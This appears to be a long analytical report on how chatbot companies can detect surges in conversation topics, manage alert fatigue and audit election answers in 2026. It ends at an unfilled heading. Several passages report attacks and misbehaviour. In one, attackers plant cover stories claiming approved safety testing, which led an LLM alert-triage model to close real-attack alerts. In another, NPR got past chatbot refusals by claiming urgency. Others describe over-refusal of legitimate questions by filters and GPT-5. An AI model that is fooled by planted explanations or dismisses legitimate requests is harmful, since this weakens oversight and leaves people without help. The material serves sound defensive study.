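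The best evidence on detecting new topics comes from hospitals. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes MUSES, a system that analyzes patients' complaints as free text. It learns 25 ordinary topics from past records, then 25 "emerging" topics from the latest ones, chosen to differ as much as possible from the ordinary topics. It then scans for hospitals, age groups and hours in which an emerging topic is unusually common.

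New York health officials reviewed the 500 strongest clusters from six years of data without knowing which method had found them. They judged 64% of those from MUSES meaningful, compared with 49% for a method that looked for unusual words. But among the top 200 from MUSES, only 26 were highly relevant to public health, while 102 were real but of little interest, such as car accidents.

After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the clusters shifted from falls and breathlessness to anxiety and depression, and then to patients who needed dialysis or methadone because their clinics had closed. Officials at the time spotted the last group by reading records and created a new "needs medication" category for it. A chatbot company could see a similar sequence after a storm, with questions about shelter followed by questions about prescriptions and insurance.

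MUSES worked less well as an early warning of COVID-19. Nearly all its strongest clusters in the spring of 2020 date from 17 March or later, more than two weeks after the city confirmed its first case. Many early patients had coughs and fevers, which an ordinary topic could cover. For the same reason, a new danger that people describe in familiar words will be hard to find in chatbot conversations.

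Privacy protection can delay discovery further. In October 2026, Google researchers described a system that builds a topic tree from conversation keywords under differential privacy. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than Urania, particularly at strong privacy settings. But the system suppresses rare keywords, and a town's name is rare in the first hours after an attack. If too few keywords survive, a language model proposes topics from its general knowledge, which can't include an event from that morning.

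### Which method should raise the alarm

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) notes that detecting drift doesn't establish its cause or consequences. A low MAUVE score could reflect an earthquake, a new prompt template or a wave of requests for weapons. A rise in weapons requests identifies the problem immediately, but only if the company already tracks them as a separate series.

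Named topics should therefore raise the urgent alerts, since reviewers can act on them within minutes. For events that the named topics miss, new clusters work better than a whole-sample score because they can reveal smaller events and come with examples to read. A whole-sample score is still worth running daily to check for broad changes, such as those caused by a product launch that nobody mentioned to the safety team.

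Once reviewers recognise a new cluster, they can write a classifier for it and run it on stored conversations from the previous weeks. This gives the topic a baseline without the nine-day wait that C2 would otherwise need.

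## Keeping the number of alerts within what reviewers can handle

Suppose a company monitors 1,000 series, each with a 1% chance of a false alert per day. Two real shifts happen each day, and the alarm rule catches 80% of them. On an average day, reviewers get about 10 false alerts and 1.6 real ones. The positive predictive value is 1.6 / 11.6, or about 14%, so roughly six alerts in seven are false.

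To judge an alert, a reviewer has to read some of the conversations behind it. Email security offers a rough guide to how long this takes. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) timed professional analysts as they checked emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Those working without AI took about 57 seconds per email. If a conversation takes as long and a reviewer reads 30 per alert, each alert takes about half an hour. The day's alerts take 5.8 hours, including five hours on false alerts.

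Two real shifts a day is a generous assumption. If there is only one every ten days, the positive predictive value falls below 1%, while the reviewers' workload hardly changes. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with formalising this problem for computer security, where real attacks are rare.

### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

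The table assumes that daily counts follow a normal distribution and that every real shift is the same size. A 1% rule catches 80% of the shifts only if each shift raises its series by about 3.2 standard deviations.

| False-alert rate | False alerts a day | Real shifts caught a day | Positive predictive value | Reviewer hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1.9 | 4% | 26 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.6 | 14% | 5.8 |
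| 0.1% | 1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 85% | 0.3 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% saves reviewers nearly five hours a day but means missing about four more real shifts a week, most of them small. The 0.1% threshold would still catch a shift of six standard deviations 99.8% of the time.

England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths uses a far stricter threshold. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* covers 135 hospital trusts and 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures, or about 16,500 series. Each series had a 0.1% chance of a false alert per year. Even so, chance may have caused up to 49 of the 255 alerts over three years, or 19%. The strict threshold keeps the proportion of meaningful alerts high, but it can also miss failing wards, and nobody knows how many it missed.

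### What studies of alert fatigue have measured

People who see many unhelpful alerts tend to ignore or override them, including the real ones, which is called alert fatigue. Much of the evidence comes from hospital software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* reviews 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Experts judged between 29% and 100% of those overrides appropriate, so a high override rate can reflect poor warnings rather than careless doctors.

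Some overrides are dangerous, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined clinics whose software already screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors there still overrode 60% of the warnings they saw. Among the doctors who overrode most often, about a third of the sampled overrides were inappropriate, and some put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

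Alert fatigue could come from having too much to process or from seeing the same warning too often. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) sought to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders, for matters such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

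The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference. New reminders also did not generally lose their effect over time. Of six that the researchers could follow, only a flu vaccination reminder had responses that peaked early and then fell, probably because patients seen later had already had the vaccine. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one kind of alert did fall, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

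The study's results suggest that a company should worry about repeated alerts and the number of alerts per case before the total number of cases. But the study was observational, and a clinician who accepts a reminder hasn't necessarily made the right decision. An annual count of visits also can't show how a clinician responds on an unusually busy day.

Reviewers' complaints are an unreliable measure of alert overload. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. Reviewers who don't complain may also have stopped relying on their alerts.

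### Alarms that need no action

Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports 150 to 400 per patient per day in intensive care. According to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, fewer than 23% are actionable (staff should intervene within a set time to prevent the patient from getting worse). An alarm can be correct and still need no action, just as a real rise in questions about a football final needs none. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether a shift was real and whether it needed action.

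Changing the settings may not be enough to reduce fatigue. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tried new default alarm settings and nurse training in one intensive care unit and concluded that these were insufficient (*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*).

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of whether hospitals could use fewer alarms without harming patients. The alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Eighteen wards in Melbourne switched at randomly assigned times to using fewer of these alarms or none. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians had decided that the alarms would be worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 days of bed use.

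On the wards that cut back on alarms, the data narrowly ruled out an increase in falls larger than that limit. On those assigned to stop completely, the increase could have been as large as 3.68 falls, so the result was uncertain. Wards in the first group met their target for alarm use in only 22 of 45 monthly checks, which makes the comparison less clear. Still, a company could copy the committee's method and decide, before changing a threshold, how many missed shifts it would accept in return for fewer alerts.

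### How public health teams handle statistical alarms

England's surveillance team handles about 100 alarms a day by giving most of them only a brief check. According to Lake and colleagues, an analyst first scores each alarm on its size, whether it repeats a recent one, whether several data systems show it, and whether it runs against the national trend. If the total score is high enough, a consultant epidemiologist usually examines the alarm. Fewer than 1% of the 67,505 alarms between August 2013 and October 2015 have scores from this second stage. The team issued an alert for 62 alarms and chose to keep monitoring another 380.

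A similar first check could help a chatbot company, but only if it rarely closed a real alert. If the check took three minutes per alert and closed three-quarters of them, the day's work in the example would fall from 5.8 hours to about two.

The share of alarms that lead to action depends on what counts as action. *Evaluation of the ability of standardized supports to improve public health response* reports that local agencies in Ontario took some action after 48% of 1,969 alerts about respiratory illness. That study counted a broad range of responses, while the English figure of one in 1,000 covers only formal alerts, so the difference doesn't show that Ontario's alarm rule was hundreds of times better.

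How many alerts people will tolerate also depends on their other duties. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data for detection of possible water contamination* describes a system that raised 85 alarms, about five a month, all of them false. Many were statistically unusual but involved very few calls. Health officials decided that five a month was too many, so the team added another condition for sending an alarm. A company can likewise require a minimum number of conversations above the expected level before sending an alert, except on topics where a single conversation is serious.

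### Ranking alerts by urgency

Sorting alerts into tiers of urgency lets reviewers look at questions about bomb threats before questions about football. The tiers work poorly if the top one fills up with familiar warnings. At a hospital in Leuven, doctors overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. A single combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced 44% of those alerts.

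Severity works better alongside other information. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ranked security alerts in eight datasets. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert would rank above a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for a random order. Severity alone averaged 0.72. Their combined score averaged 0.92 by also considering four other features:

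- how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine or account
- how many different kinds of alert these were
- how rare that kind of alert was
- whether it recurred at regular intervals

Most of the datasets came from test networks, so real companies may see a smaller gain. But the method needs no training data, and a chatbot company could easily adapt it. An alert would rank higher if several related topics had risen in the same place, and lower if the same series rose every Monday morning. Ranking doesn't reduce the number of alerts, but if reviewers run out of time, the ones they haven't read will be the least important.

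### Grouping alerts and silencing repeats

One fault can produce thousands of alerts. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines more than 4 million alerts at Huawei Cloud. In one alert storm, 2,751 alerts arrived in five hours, or about 550 an hour. A team could handle an estimated 200 an hour. A single warning of the lowest severity accounted for about 30% of the alerts. Silencing it would have left about 385 an hour, still nearly twice what the team could handle.

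The engineers also grouped alerts by cause. If a storage system fills up, the databases that depend on it start to fail minutes later, and an engineer who knows this can investigate only the storage fault. The engineers surveyed generally considered such methods effective, but Yang and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the methods hid. Engineers also had to revise the rules whenever the services changed.

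Chatbot alerts should probably be grouped if they start at about the same time, come from the same place and involve many of the same conversations. After an earthquake, reviewers could open one case covering shelters, power cuts and blood donation. But a broad group can hide a second event. If the software files every alert on election night under "election", reviewers could have to go through thousands of questions about results before they reach a threat against a polling station. The software should therefore keep alerts about the most serious harms out of any group.

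Repeated alerts are a good target for removal because people often answer them as they did before. When clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its later repeats. But this doesn't prove that removing repeats would make clinicians more attentive to the remaining alerts. A repeated alert can also mean that a shift is continuing, and the English analysts consider repetition when they score each alarm.

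A company can keep the case open, update its count, and alert reviewers again only if the series rises well above the level they last examined. Each pause in alerts should have an end date. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) is about how measures to suppress false positives accumulate and persist in collections of security rules. If a rise has a regular cause, correcting the baseline is better than pausing alerts. *AlertGuardian* (2026) gives the example of scheduled restarts that caused a surge of alerts every night.

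### Waiting for a second day or a second source

In the 1,000-series example, suppose the rule requires two days in a row above the 1% line before it produces an alert. If the days are independent, each series meets this condition by chance on 0.01% of days, so there is about one false alert every ten days across all the series. A lasting shift has a 64% chance of being above the line on both of its first two days. A one-day rule with the same false-alert rate would catch only 29% of such shifts.

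The two-day rule removes fewer false alerts if a topic in the news today is likely to be in the news tomorrow. If a fifth of false alerts recurred the next day, the rule would produce two a day. It also adds a day's delay and misses nearly every one-day event. Citations of the Persian fact-checker Factnameh surged for about two days when the 2026 war began, so the rule would have reported that surge as it was ending. The rule suits slow changes on less urgent topics.

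A second source can confirm a shift without this delay. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated attacks on a large company's network and allowed the analysts ten false alerts a day. Combining signals from linked people, devices and services raised the share of multi-system attacks caught within that limit from 62% to 81%. The simulation had unusually complete records, so this is a best case.

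For a chatbot company, the second source could be user complaints or a rise in web searches. Two classifiers run on the same conversations would be weaker confirmation, because one spam network could raise both counts.

### First review by a language model

A language model can read every alert within minutes, but published test results vary on how often it dismisses real ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of 100 security alerts, half of them real attacks, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judged 96% correctly. On another set of 35 alerts, Claude judged 89% correctly but missed one of the only five real attacks.

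*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results with the older GPT-4.1. The model had to decide for itself what evidence to look for about each of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. It dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising its work. Under four of the five, it dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing. This would be a serious weakness in the first hours of an event, when news searches may find little.

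Asking the model to check its own decisions made them worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 decisions and spoiled 79. Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to an analyst. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, and nearly all of the alerts it sent were real attacks. However, the researchers designed it after studying mistakes on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the system needs to be tested on new alerts.

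In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alerts it saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks. In the example above, those rates would leave one false alert and 0.9 to 1.1 real ones a day. Tightening the threshold from 1% to 0.1% gives almost the same result without a model. However, a stricter threshold mainly misses small shifts, while a model can dismiss a large one if it attributes it to an innocent cause.

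Attackers can supply that explanation. When Canale put cover stories into fields that an attacker could write, the model closed more alerts about real attacks. Users write much of every chatbot conversation, so an organised group could claim in its messages that its requests are part of an approved safety test. Canale's complete system limited this danger with fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, whatever the model concluded. It caught 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alerts a day, but only 17% of attack types that were not used in its tuning.

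Older machine-learning methods have a similar weakness. Lake and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the English team's past decisions. It marked only 1.3% of alarms as needing attention, but it would have assigned "no action" to eight of the 62 alarms that officials had turned into alerts. Its inputs included the human reviewers' scores, so software without them would probably do worse.

### Reviewers who defer to the model

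Having a person confirm the model's verdict offers less protection than it seems to. Bono's trial randomly assigned 167 analysts to work with or without Microsoft's own AI agent, and deliberately included some wrong verdicts. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it wrongly called harmless, while those working without the agent missed 17% of them. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the verdict made no clear difference.

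The agent also saved analysts time. Those who reviewed only the emails it had marked as malicious found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute, or 3.1 times under less favourable assumptions. Bono concludes that companies should let the agent close emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. But analysts who hadn't seen its verdict caught 83% of its dangerous mistakes, so a blind check is valuable. A chatbot company could send reviewers a fifth of the alerts its model closes, without showing them the verdict. At the error rates in Canale's simulation, this would take about an hour a day and include one wrongly closed alert about a real shift every seven to ten days.

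Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, even though all of them had completed 20 hours of training on using AI. Experience protects doctors only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of mammograms in which a wrong suggestion cut very experienced readers' accuracy from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' from 80% to 20%.

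*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence to the contrary. In this trial with real patients, physicians wrote similar notes whether or not a chatbot had prepared the consultation, which suggests that they weren't simply copying the chatbot's output. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show how often physicians would have noticed one.

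### Why events are the worst case

Alerts multiply during an event, when reviewers are also checking the model's answers and reading reports of misuse. Suppose one reviewer can handle 16 alerts in an eight-hour day, and 11.6 arrive on an ordinary day. If an attack adds 60 alerts a day for three days, about 167 will be waiting when it ends. The reviewer can then handle only 4.4 more alerts a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes 38 days.

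With two reviewers, the backlog would be about 119 alerts and would take six days to clear. Grouping alerts could help more than adding a second reviewer. If the 60 extra alerts became one case that took three hours a day, the total workload would be 8.8 hours a day, and a single reviewer could nearly keep up.

A tired team would probably close old alerts unread. The company could detect this with the security survey's "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, if it didn't count such closures as decisions. For the single reviewer, the rate would reach 78% over the three days. A yearly average would hide most of the problem, so the company should calculate the rate for each event.

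### Raising thresholds or adding people

Based on the earlier table, loosening the rule from a 0.1% false-alert rate to 1% adds about nine hours of reviewer time for each additional real shift caught, and loosening it from 1% to 5% adds about 74 hours for each. Nine hours is little time to spend catching a shift that concerns bomb-making, but a lot for one that concerns football.

A company with a fixed number of reviewers should first group alerts and limit repeats, then raise thresholds on its least serious topics. If serious alerts still go unread, it needs more reviewers, because a higher threshold would only hide the shortage. During an event, it can raise the thresholds on low-priority topics further, as long as it records the change and sets a time to reverse it.

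Temporary reviewers are useful only if they have access and training before the event. Lake and colleagues found that the analyst's experience made little difference to the decision the English team recorded. This is mildly encouraging for a company that plans to borrow staff from other teams and give them a fixed scoring form. However, nearly every alarm in those records led to no action, whoever assessed it.

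## What to do when an alert is confirmed

When reviewers confirm that a series has really risen, they still have to find out why before anyone can respond. They should work in this order:

1. Rule out a data fault or a change to the product.
2. Read a limited sample of the conversations, under access controls.
3. Decide whether the problem is wrong answers, misuse or distress, or whether there is no problem.
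4. Respond, and record what they did and why.

For the most serious harms, such as a threat against a polling station, one reviewer should start reading while another checks the data.

### Checking for a fault or a launch

A product change can look like an event in the data. In February 2026, States United, a US group that supports state election officials, was testing Google's AI answers when the answers to questions about voting shrank from about 225 words to nine. The group's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that Google had replaced its written summaries with a list of links. Some voters who got the shorter answers probably rephrased their questions and asked again, which would have raised the number of election questions without any election news.

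A log of product changes is a more reliable way to rule out a launch than a comparison with other topics, provided the log gives the time each change started and the topics and countries it covered. Most launches affect all topics, but the comparison would have failed here because questions on other subjects still got written summaries on the same days. Hourly counts also help, because a launch tends to produce a step at the moment of release, unless the company rolls it out gradually, while questions about an event follow the news.

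### Reading no more than necessary

Reviewers need to read enough conversations to recognise the problem. If a share p of the conversations behind an alert has a certain fault, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one example is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A random sample of 30 conversations has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one in ten, but only a 26% chance for a fault that affects one in 100. Finding the rarer fault with 95% probability takes about 300 conversations. A company can first have a model answer fixed questions about each conversation, as Anthropic Insights does for researchers. Reviewers then open only the few they need to check.

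Reviewers should read a random sample of conversations from the surge, because reading only those a classifier scores as most harmful would make any surge look like misuse. Software should choose the conversations and log who opens them, and a reviewer who wants to read more should need a colleague's approval.

### Matching the response to the problem

| What reviewers find | Response |
|---|---|
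| Outdated answers, when correct information is online | Force a web search |
| Questions about official facts, such as deadlines or results | Connect a live source, or show a banner that links to one |
| One kind of question that the model handles badly | Correct the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation |
| Harmful requests from a few linked accounts | Investigate the accounts |
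| Harmful requests from many unconnected people | Lower the score at which the filter blocks a request |
| Ordinary questions that the filter blocks | Raise that score |
| People in distress | Show crisis resources |
| Ordinary interest in the news | None |

One event can call for several of these responses. Where a few accounts cause most of the misuse, the company should act against those accounts before it changes a filter, because a filter affects everyone. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a similar division of work, in which classifiers detect possible violations and a threat intelligence team investigates coordinated abuse.

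Crisis resources have to suit the user's location as well as their problem. Roxana, the woman in wartime Tehran, probably had a recorded location outside Iran, so software that used it to choose a helpline could have given her a number for the wrong country. The model can ask where the person is, and staff should check before an event that the numbers work and that someone answers in the right language.

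The record should include the cause, how many conversations staff read, and each change they made with its end date. The company can later use these records to calculate what share of its alerts were real and to exclude confirmed events from its baselines. Responses to an alert can also change the series. A banner that answers people's questions may reduce follow-up questions, and someone who doesn't know about the banner may think that interest has faded.

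### What companies did in 2026

ChatGPT referred questions about the 2024 election results to news organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* argued that a model OpenAI didn't trust on election results might be wrong about other subjects too. The outlet asked for ChatGPT's general error rate and got only vague replies.

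For 2026, OpenAI put voting information into the chat. ChatGPT now draws on details of registration, deadlines and polling places that Democracy Works, a nonprofit, compiles with state and local officials and monitors for changes. After the polls close, ChatGPT also shows live vote counts from the Associated Press for elections in the United States and Brazil.

OpenAI also found an alternative to refusing some image requests. If a user asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, ChatGPT draws a cartoon instead of a realistic image. A cartoon is harder to pass off as evidence, and satirists can still use it. The rules against election interference apply to cartoons too.

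When someone asks Claude about voter registration, polling places, election dates or ballots, Anthropic's app displays a banner with a link to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. The banner is separate from the model's answer, so it still appears when the answer is wrong, but the user has to notice it and click the link.

Anthropic also tested whether its models would search the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched on 92% of the prompts and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. At those rates, if 500,000 people asked such questions in a day, 25,000 to 40,000 would get answers based only on training data. The company could prevent this by forcing a search whenever a classifier recognises a question about voting.

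But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested Sonnet 4.6 and five other models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. Even with web search available, only 64% of Sonnet's English answers were accurate and complete. The two tests used different questions, but together they show that a model can search the web and still often fail to answer well.

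Models sometimes give wrong answers, and one reason is that old rules remain online. Arizona voters whose ballot signature doesn't match the one on file have five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix it, but five of the six models gave the old limit of five business days. A live source that officials keep up to date should prevent this kind of mistake more reliably than a search.

Skipping the search still appears worse. When a model cited no sources, probably because it hadn't searched, only a third of its answers were complete. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were.

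### What the audits found

The day before the midterms, NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the findings. In October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

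Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude once gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that the researchers did part of the work through the developer API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that Claude's API and web answers were similar when it compared them. This answers much of the objection, although the comparison was internal. An audit of only the model's text would also leave out the banner, which might have led some voters to check a wrong date.

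OpenAI objected that the experiment was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent ordinary use. That objection applies better to a second test, in which NPR's journalists posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five declined at first. NPR overcame most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry, and four chatbots then gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. Anthropic said Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts. It also said it had recently changed the default instructions to improve how Claude answers such requests, which is an example of correcting a system prompt.

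Other audits produced very different error rates. In States United's first round of tests, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors. In the second round, in early 2026, the researchers found none. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found factual errors in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections.

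| Audit | Date | Questions | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Sept–Oct 2025 | How to register, election dates | 6.9% and 8.2% |
| States United, second round | Jan–Feb 2026 | Common voter questions in three states | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Elections in the news | Nearly 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
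| IFPG | October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% |

These figures don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026, because the teams tested different products with different questions. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or lawsuits, where mistakes were likely. Even within one study, the error rate depends on which questions are counted. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), IFPG's error rate was 5.1% over all voter questions, about a third of the rate for voting logistics.

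States United's 0% also needs some care, because at least 79 of the 402 responses in that round contained only links and had no text that could be wrong. Even if the other 323 had no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Many of the answers were also unhelpful. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor and mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses.

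### Asking the same questions every day

Counting users' questions could not have revealed these mistakes. A person who gets a wrong deadline usually believes it and leaves, so the conversation looks successful. A company that monitors only questions could detect the Election Day surge within an hour and still give thousands of voters the wrong date.

A single audit before the campaign isn't enough either. Early in 2026, Arizona moved that year's primary from 4 August to 21 July, so an answer that was right in January was soon wrong. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for systems that ask models the same questions daily or weekly, mainly because nobody can find out now what a model would have answered last month.

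*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest design so far. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, with additions such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They also included 32 unrelated questions, which brought the total to more than 12,600 prompts. They gave most of these prompts to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024.

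The researchers used different kinds of questions to help explain changes:

- **Stable election questions**, such as how the election process works, should get the same answer all season. If the answers change, the company has probably changed something.
- **Time-sensitive questions**, such as which events might affect the race, can also change because of the news.
- **Unrelated questions**, from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, show whether a change affects the whole model or only its answers about elections.

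Eight of the models had no access to the internet, so news reports could not directly change their answers. To compare answers over time, the researchers converted each one into an embedding, u, and calculated its distance from another answer, v:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated.

Cen and colleagues found gradual drift as well as sudden shifts. Some shifts matched updates companies had announced, but others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across many questions. The researchers suggest that companies may have adjusted their safeguards after debates or scandals, but couldn't confirm this.

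The study measured change rather than accuracy, and a company needs to measure both. Replacing "five business days" with "five calendar days" would barely change an embedding, but someone could lose their vote because of it. The researchers also used APIs, so they may have missed safeguards in the consumer apps. Their design was affordable, though, at about $45,000 including free credits from OpenAI and Google, or $400 a day for all 12 models and a comparison with Google Search.

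A company could run a smaller version on its own product, with the same system prompt, search tool and filters that users get. Suppose it asks 500 questions a day with known answers and normally gets 5% wrong. By chance, the daily error rate would have a standard deviation of

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 500) ≈ 1 percentage point

An alarm line three standard deviations above the usual error rate would be at about 7.9%, and if errors doubled to 10%, the daily rate would cross it on 94% of days. With only 100 questions, the line would be at 11.5%, and the same doubling would cross it on about 30% of days. The real variation should be smaller than these figures assume, because the questions stay the same and the same few will tend to produce errors.

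Some test questions should require a fact without asking for it directly. In Utah, voters must write a four-digit identifier on a postal ballot, but officials can still count the ballot without it if the signature matches. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 10 of 12 answers explained this exception when they asked about the rule, but only 4 of 36 did when they asked broader questions about voting by post. A test of only direct questions would give the company too much confidence.

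A model can grade most of the answers, but people need to check the ones it marks as errors. In the same study, a model that classified replies to misleading questions was right 92% to 100% of the time. If a grader wrongly marked 8% of correct answers as errors, there would be 38 false errors a day in the example, more than the 25 real ones. People would then have about 60 short answers to check each day, which is manageable.

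Fixed questions also go out of date during an event. Cen and colleagues added Kamala Harris to their questions two days after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. A company has to respond faster than that after an attack. Staff can write ten questions from what officials have confirmed, add several whose correct answer is that nobody knows yet, and update the answers as the facts change.

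### When caution does harm

Having the model refuse a sensitive topic or send everyone elsewhere is the quickest response to a surge and may prevent some wrong answers, but it also turns people away when they most need help. Suppose a company tightens its filter on a day with 50,000 election conversations, 100 of them harmful. The new setting blocks 90 of the harmful conversations instead of 70, but it also blocks 2% of the legitimate ones instead of 0.5%. That means it blocks 20 more harmful conversations and about 750 more legitimate ones.

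Anthropic's election tests are a useful example of how to check a new setting before applying it. They use 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, and a model loses points for refusing a legitimate request as well as for helping with a harmful one. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. A filter that wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests would block about six of the 300, enough to notice. The company should also add requests in the words people are using that day, to cover new names and slang.

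Models may already refuse some questions more often when the topic is in the news. Metaxa and Engler's monitoring project, AI Watchman, queries models on hundreds of topics each week. It recorded more refusals by GPT-5 on abortion in September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion pills. The rate returned to normal a week later. We can't tell from this evidence whether OpenAI changed anything, but women in Texas would have had particular reason to ask about abortion that week.

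Companies disagree about how much to restrict. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, found in June that Google's default search still left out AI answers on elections, although its Gemini app gave them. In their tests for bias, OpenAI and Anthropic count some political refusals as faults. Bernard doubts that a refusal is a sign of bias. His doubt is reasonable if a model refuses both sides equally, but the refusal still leaves the user without an answer.

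The case for restriction is strongest when a wrong answer could keep someone from voting and an official tool can give a better answer. For example, a chatbot often doesn't have the user's address, so when someone asks for the nearest polling place, it should send them to the state's lookup page. In States United's tests, ChatGPT mentioned an official site in 88% of such answers. For most other questions, a chatbot can give both the answer and the official link.

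Restriction is harder to justify for false claims about elections, which models handle fairly well. The six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested rejected 91% of misleading claims in English and endorsed 1%. But they did worse on claims that journalists had covered less, and a new rumour will have had little coverage. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion, told NPR that chatbots should be compared with ordinary search. People whom a chatbot turns away will look elsewhere, possibly at a worse source.

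A company should include legitimate questions in its daily test and track how many the model refuses. Any restriction the company adds during an event should end on a set date unless someone renews it.

### What EU law asks of chatbot companies

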